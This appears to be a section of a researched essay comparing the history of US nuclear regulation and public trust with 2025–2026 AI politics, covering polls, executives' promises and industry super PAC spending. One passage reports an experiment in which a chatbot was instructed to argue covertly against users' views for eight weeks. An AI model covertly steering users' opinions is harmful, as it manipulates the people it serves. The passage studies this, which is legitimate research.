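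Most of the collapse in orders came before the accident, so the accident can't be the main cause. The timing doesn't rule out regulation, because the number of federal guides was rising fastest in the years when orders collapsed. Utilities in 1975 faced both weak demand and fast-changing rules, and the order data can't show which mattered more. The accident's effect is clearest in the plants then under construction, though it varied a great deal among them. St Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while some of the others cost more than three times as much.

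Both sides consider rule changes during construction especially expensive. Some changes came that late because the AEC had licensed large plants before it finished the safety research, especially on emergency cooling. Koomey reports that builders also started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. The light oversight of the 1960s therefore probably caused part of the heavy and disruptive oversight of the 1970s. This is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma, and it suggests that earlier rules might have been cheaper than fewer rules. No study has tested that, because no country built the same reactors under both approaches.

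The stricter rules had benefits that cost studies don't measure. The paper *Uranium Triangle* (2022) concludes that ending the favourable political arrangement the industry enjoyed after 1954 made American plants safer. This does not show that every rule was worth its cost, and some almost certainly weren't.

### The regulator's new mission

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which Congress had passed with large majorities from both parties. It capped some of the NRC's fees for applicants and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement, so that the agency would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a new statement that describes the agency's work as enabling the safe use of nuclear technology.

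In 1974, Congress took the duty to promote reactors away from the regulators. The 2024 wording does not quite restore the dual mandate, because a regulator can avoid unnecessary limits without promoting reactors. But the NRC must now consider the benefits of the industry it regulates, which is roughly what Willard Libby wanted in 1955 when he worried about unnecessary regulation.

President Trump went further on 23 May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One, Executive Order 14300, directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to rewrite most of its rules. According to Pielke, it also called for clearer limits on when the agency can require design changes during construction. Such changes are the best-documented complaint in the cost studies.

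The order also directed the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so that no dose is entirely safe. The ALARA rule requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. Its opponents say the rule has no stopping point, because any saving elsewhere lets a company afford more protection. That is a fair worry in theory, but neither Eash-Gates and colleagues nor Forsyth and colleagues measured how much the rule adds to the cost of building a reactor.

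The order blamed the NRC for the shortage of reactors, noting that only two of those it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The official figures do not support that conclusion, because utilities ordered no reactors between 1979 and 2003, so the agency had no new projects to turn down for most of that time.

The NRC has moved quickly since then. According to *Beyond the Hype*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026), the agency completed more than 700 licensing actions in 2025, 90 per cent of them ahead of schedule, while losing many of its staff. In March 2026 it finished Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors unlike the existing ones. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense gained the power to approve some advanced test reactors themselves. The Department of Energy also lends money to nuclear projects and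 aims to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, so the dual mandate has returned for those test reactors.

Faster licensing could mean that the old process was wasteful, as its critics always said, or that fewer people are now checking the work. A count of decisions is consistent with both explanations. Evidence that could distinguish them, such as the number of errors reviewers catch or the questions they ask applicants, would take longer to collect and attract less attention.

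In July 2026, the Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* proposed that Congress end mandatory licensing hearings and that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards confine itself to new and high-risk questions. The proposal would remove or narrow the oversight the public received in 1957 in return for the liability cap. A reasonable argument for it is that hearings on unopposed plants seldom changed anything in the 1960s. The group also asked for more NRC staff in key offices, contrary to the 2025 cuts.

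### Data centres as a reason for reform

The 2025 orders tied nuclear power to artificial intelligence. One told the Department of Energy to begin designating some AI data centres as critical defence facilities, which advanced reactors could then supply. In November 2025, AI Now, a research institute critical of the large technology companies, published the main attack on this link, *Fission for Algorithms*. In it, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that AI companies' claims to need power urgently have put regulators under unprecedented pressure to abandon well-tested safety principles without a researched alternative.

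Guerra and Khlaaf report that technology companies want between 5 and 50 extra gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and takes ten to twenty years to develop, so new reactors cannot meet even the low figure in time. Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that the public would take on more radiation risk in exchange for a benefit that the reactors can't deliver on schedule. They also object to technology companies investing in the firms that will build their reactors, and to plans for AI models to draft licensing documents. A company writes a safety case partly so that its engineers learn why the plant is safe, and they may not learn this if a model writes it, even if the model makes no mistakes.

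Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about timing is sound, but their causal claim is weaker. The campaign to loosen nuclear rules is decades older than the data centres, and Congress passed the ADVANCE Act before Microsoft, Google and Amazon announced a series of nuclear deals in the autumn of 2024. AI gave the reformers a new reason, which a presidential order uses, but they might well have won most of the same changes without it. Guerra and Khlaaf also do not show that the linear no-threshold model and ALARA are worth what they cost. Their main argument for keeping these principles is that they have long been in use, and Pielke's side could ask for more than that.

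In the Calvert Cliffs case, the AEC's lawyers warned of a power shortage. Supporters of the 2025 orders warn of a shortage that could cause the United States to lose a race in AI. In both cases, officials argued that the country could not wait for a slower review. The AI companies' promises to the public are a separate matter from their demand for electricity.

### What else holds reactors back

If regulation were the main obstacle, companies with plenty of money and a friendly government should now be ordering reactors. Pendleton and Schuessler counted the nuclear deals that large technology companies had announced by March 2026. Together the deals could supply about 13 gigawatts, or 102 terawatt-hours a year, which is less than a fifth of a mid-range forecast of data centres' demand in 2035. About half the capacity comes from contracts to buy electricity, mostly from plants that already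 exist or are reopening, such as the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The companies prefer to be customers, and none has placed an order large enough to pay for a fleet of reactors.

Other sources of power are easier to get. Developers planned to add 43 gigawatts of solar capacity in the United States in 2026 alone. Pendleton and Schuessler compare this with the 13 gigawatts of nuclear power in all the nuclear deals through the mid-2030s. The comparison is a little unfair because solar panels average about a quarter of their rated output and reactors around 90 per cent, but even so, one year of new solar panels would produce nearly as much electricity as all those deals.

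The Carnegie Endowment listed the remaining problems in April 2025. American manufacturers had lost much of their ability to make reactor parts, and nobody in the country yet produced the richer fuel that some new designs need. The country also had too few trained engineers and welders and no permanent storage for spent fuel. Investors remember Vogtle, which was seven years late and $17 billion over budget, and a South Carolina project that its owners abandoned in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Pendleton and Schuessler put Vogtle's overrun at more than $30 billion, but that is closer to the plant's total cost of about $35 billion.

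Regulation contributed to some of this. The United States stopped building reactors for thirty years and lost its welders and factories, and if the rules helped stop construction, they are partly to blame for that loss. *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), by the energy research firm Rhodium Group, counts the NRC's added licensing requirements as one of many causes of rising costs. According to Pielke, the Department of Energy's review of Vogtle instead blamed unfinished engineering, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and components that failed their tests 40 to 80 per cent of the time. The second of the two reactors cost less to build than the first, which gives some support to the reformers' hope that repetition would lower costs.

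NuScale, a company developing small nuclear reactors, got further with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission than its rivals. The commission had certified an earlier version of NuScale's design, and the company planned to build six reactors in Idaho with federal support. In November 2023 it cancelled the project because costs had risen and too few utilities were willing to buy the electricity.

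## Media counts, opinion polls and experiments on trust

Researchers have used magazine indexes, polls and psychology experiments to study the public's views on nuclear power and their influence, but these sources do not always agree. Cost records can't show what the public thought by 1975, when orders for American reactors collapsed, or whether its opinion mattered. The official archives can't explain the public's mood in the 1950s either.

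### Magazine titles and congressional hearings

To test their theory of policy monopoly, Baumgartner and Jones measured nuclear power's public image year by year. *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991) uses the titles listed under nuclear power in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of general American magazines. They judged whether an industry executive would be pleased or unhappy to see each title. The number of titles in a year measured attention, and the balance of pleasing and unpleasing titles measured tone. For Congress, they used published summaries of hearings to record which committee held each hearing and whether the hearing was critical of the industry. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their later book, also lists stock prices, regulatory data and "reality checks", meaning separate evidence on how bad the underlying problem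 was.

Baumgartner and Jones found two waves of media attention to nuclear power. During the first, in the 1950s, article titles were mostly favourable. Unfavourable titles overtook favourable ones towards the end of the 1960s, but the number of articles did not peak until after Three Mile Island. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy dominated congressional hearings for most of the 1960s. In the 1970s hearings multiplied, spread to many other committees and became more critical. So the tone changed first, and attention and venue changed together over the following decade. Baumgartner and Jones think changes in image and venue drive each other, so they don't insist on a strict order.

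Even before the Joint Committee lost its powers, other committees could hold hearings on nuclear power. Congress has strict rules about which committee may consider a bill, but *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner 1995) points out that committees have much more freedom over hearings with no bill attached, so an ambitious chairman could use them to encroach on another committee's subject.

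This order fits the theory well, but it has another possible explanation. The surge in reactor orders came just before the change in tone. More sites meant more neighbours with a reason to object and more events for magazines to report, so the tone may have soured because of the building itself and not because people felt let down by a promise. The choice of cases is also a problem, because nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco are all industries that lost, and Baumgartner and Jones describe their book as being about how powerful industries "can be defeated". They also open the proposal by stating that Americans in 1955 "were convinced" that electricity would be too cheap to meter. Magazine titles can't support that, since they reflect what editors chose to print. In *Studying Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson describe the larger data set that grew out of this work. They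 published it with full documentation, so other researchers can at least check the coding.

### How the "progress" account lost ground

Titles show whether coverage was friendly, but not how it presented its subject. For *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani sampled television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns around major events from Hiroshima to Chernobyl. They sorted the contents into "packages", each made up of a central idea and the images and catchphrases that usually come with it.

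The "progress" package presented nuclear power as part of society's commitment to technical development and economic growth, and it had no serious rival for about twenty years. The press paid little attention when the Fermi reactor partly melted in 1966. Gamson and Modigliani argue that this was because journalists had no story about nuclear power in which an accident would have meant anything. By the late 1970s they had several. One, "runaway", was about a technology that nobody could control any more, another was about companies and officials who answered to no one, and a third countered the promise of cheap power by holding that reactors cost too much. "Progress" survived alongside these, partly by becoming an argument for independence from foreign oil after the 1973 embargo.

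*From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that borrows Gamson and Modigliani's method, identifies four successive anti-nuclear packages over 34 years, with names such as "Pandora's Box" and "Mirage". It concludes that this rhetoric existed beyond what the media reported. Favourable press coverage in 1960 therefore does not prove that nobody objected.

The way nuclear power is presented to the public has kept changing. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes a publicity campaign for nuclear power that the George W. Bush administration launched in 2001, after blackouts in California. The campaign presented nuclear power as a middle way to energy independence. After the attacks of 11 September, news coverage portrayed reactors as possible terrorist targets. Rising energy prices after 2004 made the energy argument attractive again.

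Public opinion turned against nuclear power later than magazine coverage did. In a 1975 Harris poll, 63 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19 per cent opposed it. By then, magazine titles had been mostly unfavourable for years and utilities had almost stopped ordering plants, so majority opposition can't have been the cause. The opposition that mattered in the early 1970s came from small, organised groups that went to court. Support slid in the later 1970s, the two sides were nearly even in the weeks after Three Mile Island, and by the mid-1980s a clear majority was opposed.

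Since 1994 Gallup has asked about the use of nuclear energy rather than the building of new plants. Support reached 62 per cent in 2010 and was still 57 per cent in 2012, a year after Fukushima. It then fell to 44 per cent in 2016 and recovered to 61 per cent by 2025. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made nuclear power look less necessary in 2016. If so, public support for nuclear power depends at least as much on the price of the alternatives as on accidents or publicity.

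### Being told of benefits

A promise of abundance is about benefits and need not mention safety, but it could still make people less worried about safety. Psychologists have tested whether it does by studying perceived risk, which is how dangerous people judge a technology to be, whatever its measured danger. Across a list of technologies, people who rate one as very beneficial usually rate it as low in risk too. This is surprising because actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things they keep are mostly useful.

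Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both risks and benefits from a general feeling of liking or disliking. In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to explosives. Half of the students had about five seconds for each answer, which left little time for anything except a feeling. The correlation between the risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, where zero means no link and −1 means that one rating always falls as the other rises. For nuclear plants the figures were −0.30 and −0.07, but neither can be distinguished from zero in groups this small.

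The second experiment is closer to a publicity campaign. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the group, the passages argued that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low. No passage covered both risks and benefits. According to the high-benefit passage on nuclear power, which reads rather like a speech from the 1950s, reactors could supply power "in an almost unlimited amount" and contribute greatly to prosperity.

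For all three technologies, students who read about high benefits lowered their average rating of the risk, though they had read nothing about risk. Reading about risk also changed how students rated benefits. After a passage on the safety record of nuclear power, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. But telling students that nuclear power had few benefits did not make it seem riskier, which suggests that a promise can reduce worry and that disappointment over it may not bring the worry back.

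Many readers did not respond as the averages suggest. A passage shifted the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half of the time. The other rating, which the passage did not mention, moved as predicted in 34 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 22 per cent and did not change in 44 per cent, a net gain of about 12 in every 100 readers. No control group read an irrelevant passage, so it is hard to know how much the ratings would have changed anyway. The paper also gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another.

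Finucane and colleagues do not rule out that some students reasoned their way to the second rating. More important here, the students answered minutes after reading, heard no counterarguments, and gave no opinion on rules or regulators. The experiment supports only one small step in the argument that promises weaken oversight.

### Losing trust and regaining it

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic, who also worked on the benefit experiments, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear plant in their community and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad news had far more effect than the good news. Slovic suggested that this is because bad events are usually specific and visible, while good ones are often just the absence of an accident, and because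 people find sources of bad news more believable. He added that people who distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds, so their distrust persists.

Only one of the positive items raised trust by much. It described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe. American licensing hearings never gave neighbours any comparable power. The item was hypothetical and the respondents were students, but the result casts doubt on attempts to win trust through advertising.

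Later researchers have questioned how general the asymmetry is. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues ran two surveys on the nuclear and food industries and confirmed that the kind of news mattered, but so did the trust people already had. People who already distrusted the industry trusted it less after both bad and good news, and they judged good news to be less positive than other people did. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon reached a similar view in 2004 from a British study of genetically modified food. On this account, people's existing trust or distrust survives most of what they hear. If Slovic is right, one scandal can undo years of a campaign's publicity, whereas if the critics are right, the publicity mostly pleases people who were already convinced and the scandal mostly confirms the suspicions of the rest.

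The long record of polls on nuclear power partly supports each view. Opinion turned against reactors around the time of Three Mile Island, as Slovic would expect, but support later recovered, and it fell only slightly in the first year after Fukushima.

### American opinion on AI in autumn 2026

Polls show that the public uses AI more each year and wants more control over it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 per cent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, nearly as many to protecting workers, and only about half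 to promoting innovation. They spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the road he works, a prospect that a company might describe as cheap freight.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3 per cent had a lot. It also found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This figure may overstate support, because few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose safety standards, and the question included a delay but no drawback for the respondent. Respondents were more divided when given a harder choice, with 30 per cent wanting companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody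 could evaluate their safety and 47 per cent wanting them to slow down.

Question wording matters in other polls too. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and 53 per cent expected more harm than good while 34 per cent expected more good. AP-NORC (2026), in a survey with the data organisation USAFacts, asked about society over the next decade, and 52 per cent expected more harm while 14 per cent expected more good. Daily use of chatbots had meanwhile risen from 6 to 11 per cent in two years.

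Whom people would trust to regulate AI is a separate question from whether they want regulation. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, let people choose up to three bodies from a list. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

| Trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
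| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Even the most popular choice drew less than half of respondents. People may like independent experts partly because the phrase does not specify who would appoint and pay them. The government could do both, but trust in it is also low. In the survey with USAFacts, only 44 per cent trusted information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount.

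The only good news for the industry in the same October survey was that opinion of AI had improved. In September, 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. By 1–5 October the figures were 46 and 45, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026). The change followed a White House summit at which President Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, and it was largest among groups inclined to support him. Net favourability rose by 16 points among Republicans and 22 among men over 55. This pattern suggests that the summit had an effect, but 59 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Both groups also ended up within two points of their December 2025 levels, so the September figures may have been unusually low. Several AI company leaders had called for a slowdown in September, when there were many warnings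 about the dangers of AI.

People can like AI more without wanting fewer rules for it. In the October survey 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, as did 57 per cent of those who said they loved the technology. If liking AI simply lowered people's sense of risk, and with it their demand for rules, few enthusiasts would want more regulation. People also seem to judge the technology separately from the companies that make it. In July, 23 per cent of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies favourably and 65 per cent unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Distrust of AI leaders is mostly distrust of a type of person, since in October 65 per cent of Americans did not know who Sam Altman of OpenAI was and 83 per cent did not know who Dario Amodei of Anthropic was.

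The distrust seems to have been growing for some time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that the few surveys that repeated their questions found concern about risks rising over the preceding years. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a national American survey from 2023, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulation, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The experiments of 2000 did not show this link, though the survey shows only a correlation. A German survey from the same year complicates the finding. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that support for legal requirements in that survey depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy adequate.

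### Experiments with messages about AI

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or praised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Critics have accused AI companies of talking about distant dangers to draw attention away from current ones, but such talk does not seem to have that effect, at least over the length of a survey.

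Opinions about rules are harder to study in this way, because support depends on the particular rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. These differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms drafted them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This design can show which features of a rule attract support, but not whether a campaign would change anyone's mind, because participants saw no advertisements.

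AI companies also have a means of persuasion that reactor makers never had, because their product talks to customers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test what a company could do with one. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three states, let them use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

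| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect is small, and on the question about $1,500 a month it can't be distinguished from zero. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never heard the argument. The subject should have been an easy one, since few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about money and jobs. Those who did hear the argument moved by perhaps 0.07 standard deviations, still far less than after the open conversation. Users of the covert version were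 also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to go on using it.

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller trial that was closer to promoting a technology. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Praise for a technology can therefore affect opinion for longer than the few minutes that Finucane and colleagues measured, provided that people sit through it.

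The experiment could overstate or understate how much a company's chatbot would persuade people. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to persuade and keep using it for years.

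### Promotion and distrust at the same time

In experiments, people who read a paragraph about a technology's benefits judge it safer within minutes. But AI companies have advertised their products heavily, and three quarters of Americans do not trust the people in charge. Velez and colleagues' results suggest the simplest explanation, that people are sure to attend to a message in an experiment but may ignore it in everyday life. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that persuasion works better in experiments than outside them.

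The students in Oregon read only one passage, while the public hears conflicting news about AI. In October, 83 per cent of Americans were hearing news about AI, and a third said it was an equal mix of good and bad. Some of the bad news comes from the companies, whose leaders have warned of disaster and promised plenty in the same year. That makes AI an unusual case and a poor test of a campaign that promises only abundance. Strauss, by contrast, did not warn the science writers that reactors might end civilisation.

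Distrust could also cause promotion, because an industry has most reason to advertise when people dislike it. The two would then rise together even if every advertisement slightly reduced distrust. The polls can't settle this because they can't show what Americans would have thought without the advertising. A company could test the effect by running its advertisements in some cities and not others, and it may already have done so, but it has no obligation to publish the result.

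Commenting on the September poll, Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". The benefit experiments support this advice. Slovic's students would probably have advised the industry to give somebody else the power to stop it. The 86 per cent who want independent standards seem closer to the students' view.

Whether any of this affects the law may depend on how much people care about the issue, which is separate from what they think of it. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress to deal with was 7 per cent in December 2025, 16 per cent in September 2026 and 21 per cent in October. The share for inflation was 61 per cent. In Baumgartner and Jones's count of magazine article titles, nuclear power also got a bad reputation years before it received much attention, and other committees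 of Congress got involved as the attention grew. But polls and magazine titles measure different things, and one industry's history is weak evidence of what will happen in another.

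## The AI industry's campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The public uses AI products more each year but distrusts the leaders of the companies that make them. The industry has responded with separate activities aimed at different audiences, although journalists and critics often describe them as a single campaign. Executives publish essays and give speeches saying AI will bring abundance. Advocacy groups that take industry money run advertisements about AI policy. Super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, try to elect friendly legislators. Some of the same people fund both the advocacy groups and the super PACs, but only the super PACs have to name their donors.

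### What the executives promised

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, revived Strauss's phrase in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025. He wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within grasp, and that intelligence and energy would both become extremely plentiful in the 2030s. He reasoned that once machines built the data centres, the cost of intelligence would fall nearly to the cost of the electricity it uses. The phrase is as ambiguous as it was when Strauss used it. Power companies meter electricity, so even if Altman is right about the cost, somebody will probably still charge for AI by the amount used. OpenAI already charges software developers by the token, a fragment of a word, and most individual subscribers a flat monthly fee.

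In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. At that rate, a job that costs $100 now would cost 10 cents in three years. Anyone can check the claim because companies publish their prices, and his own example, a 150-fold fall in the price per token between early 2023 and mid-2024, was faster than that. But the rate is a poor guide to customers' bills, because newer models often work through a problem at length before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold while a task takes twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The utility president who called Strauss's promise a myth made a similar point about fuel.

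Other promises vary in how easily an outsider could test them:

| Promise | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and its partners, January 2025: $500 billion of American data centres in four years | Company accounts and construction records, by early 2029 |
| Altman, February 2025: the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year | Published price lists |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that find new insights in 2026, perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027 | Events in those years, though he hedged both dates |
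| Amodei, October 2024: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Medical records, once people agree that the clock has started |
| Musk, November 2025: work becomes optional in 10 to 20 years | Perhaps employment figures, but he did not define "optional" |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his promise in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The five to ten years he promised begin only when what he calls powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. He also wrote that people at AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits. He has given timelines for harms as well as benefits. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

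Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI and the carmaker Tesla, makes the largest promises with the fewest details. The theme of Tesla's fourth master plan, of September 2025, is "sustainable abundance", and one of its principles is that growth is infinite. When a reader complained that the plan lacked specifics, Musk called the criticism fair.

In its industrial policy paper of April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. Governments and other employers would have to carry out these proposals, so OpenAI made no promise that it could break. By contrast, the manufacturers who sold reactors at a fixed price in the 1960s took on the risk of cost overruns themselves.

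Nobody has produced a budget or memo that connects these texts. They look like the work of several competitors who each need investors, staff and public patience.

### The two political networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and became the largest of the industry's political networks. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, that the network put $20 million into a super PAC for Democrats and $20 million into one for Republicans. Public First started some months later to oppose it and copied its structure. Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, calls for AI safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic.

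| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
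| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |

Totals for Leading the Future differ. Koltai puts the total at $125 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, counts $80.8 million for the network's super PACs. The network had announced more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure includes affiliated groups, some of which may not publish accounts, which could explain part of the gap. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

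The two sides were much closer in what they spent on candidates. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, and the tracker attributes $37.6 million of that to Leading the Future, the network that wants light rules. Public First and any smaller groups therefore spent slightly more.

Anthropic's part in this needs as much scrutiny as the Brockmans'. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the company stipulated its money could not pay for elections. Public First Action has still passed about $24 million to three super PACs, by Koltai's figures. It may have kept to Anthropic's condition by using other donors' money, but a gift that pays for a group's other work frees more of the rest for elections. Outsiders can't trace the money because the group does not have to name its donors. Amodei also gave $1 million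 of his own to the network. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* pointed out that Public First described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a company worth $380 billion.

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, treats both networks as one problem in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that they copied the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward friends in both parties. This describes the method fairly, but the combined total hides the fact that the two networks' donors want opposite things from Congress.

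### Buying a grassroots movement

Build American AI runs the network's issue advertising. Its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, and promised to "highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". It is the closest thing the AI industry has to an abundance campaign with a staff and a budget, but the advertisements reporters have described are more about China, jobs and state laws than about abundance.

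The group has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found from Google's and Meta's records that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect the names, or a little over a dollar for each. In the advertisements, it asked people to leave their contact details to help the American industry "beat China". Some lines, such as "Congress must act now", could attract people who want stricter rules, but the group's template for letters to legislators contains a request to "clear away unnecessary regulations". These supporters are probably real people, unlike many of the signatories of the 1935 telegrams, but nobody knows how many understood what they were supporting.

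It has also paid social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's, according to a WIRED report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that also draws on WIRED, says that influencers were offered $5,000 a video and given sample scripts, and that the campaign sought left-of-centre audiences. The newsletter also describes a news site where more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, and which a researcher traced to consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. If these accounts are right, the method resembles that of the electric companies' publicity bureaus in the 1920s, which relied on readers not knowing who had written the story. But the accounts are second-hand, and nobody has yet obtained the group's files.

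Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became the most disputed part of the industry in 2026. Build American AI responded with a campaign that began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group had about $50 million in cash and set up another super PAC, Building the Future, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The campaign's message was that construction must benefit communities first. The group praised Texas, where the governor wanted companies to pay for the infrastructure they need, and Georgia, which exempts data centres from some taxes. It promised local revenue and fair bills, and these promises were better than Altman's in that residents can check them.

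### Advertisements that leave out AI

Bellingcat studied more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 elections. Many of the AI networks' advertisements did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future ultimately paid for both. Public First's committees did the same, and in Texas they backed a Republican and a Democrat with opposite messages about Trump.

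Political committees of all kinds advertise on whatever they think will win votes, and AI was still not a leading issue for most voters, so leaving AI out of the ads does not prove an intention to deceive. But ads that don't mention AI cannot have persuaded the public that it will bring abundance. The spending better fits Stigler's account of regulation as something an industry buys. Voters are also badly placed to object, because the law makes a committee put its name on an advertisement, but a name such as Think Big or Jobs and Democracy doesn't show that the donors care about AI law.

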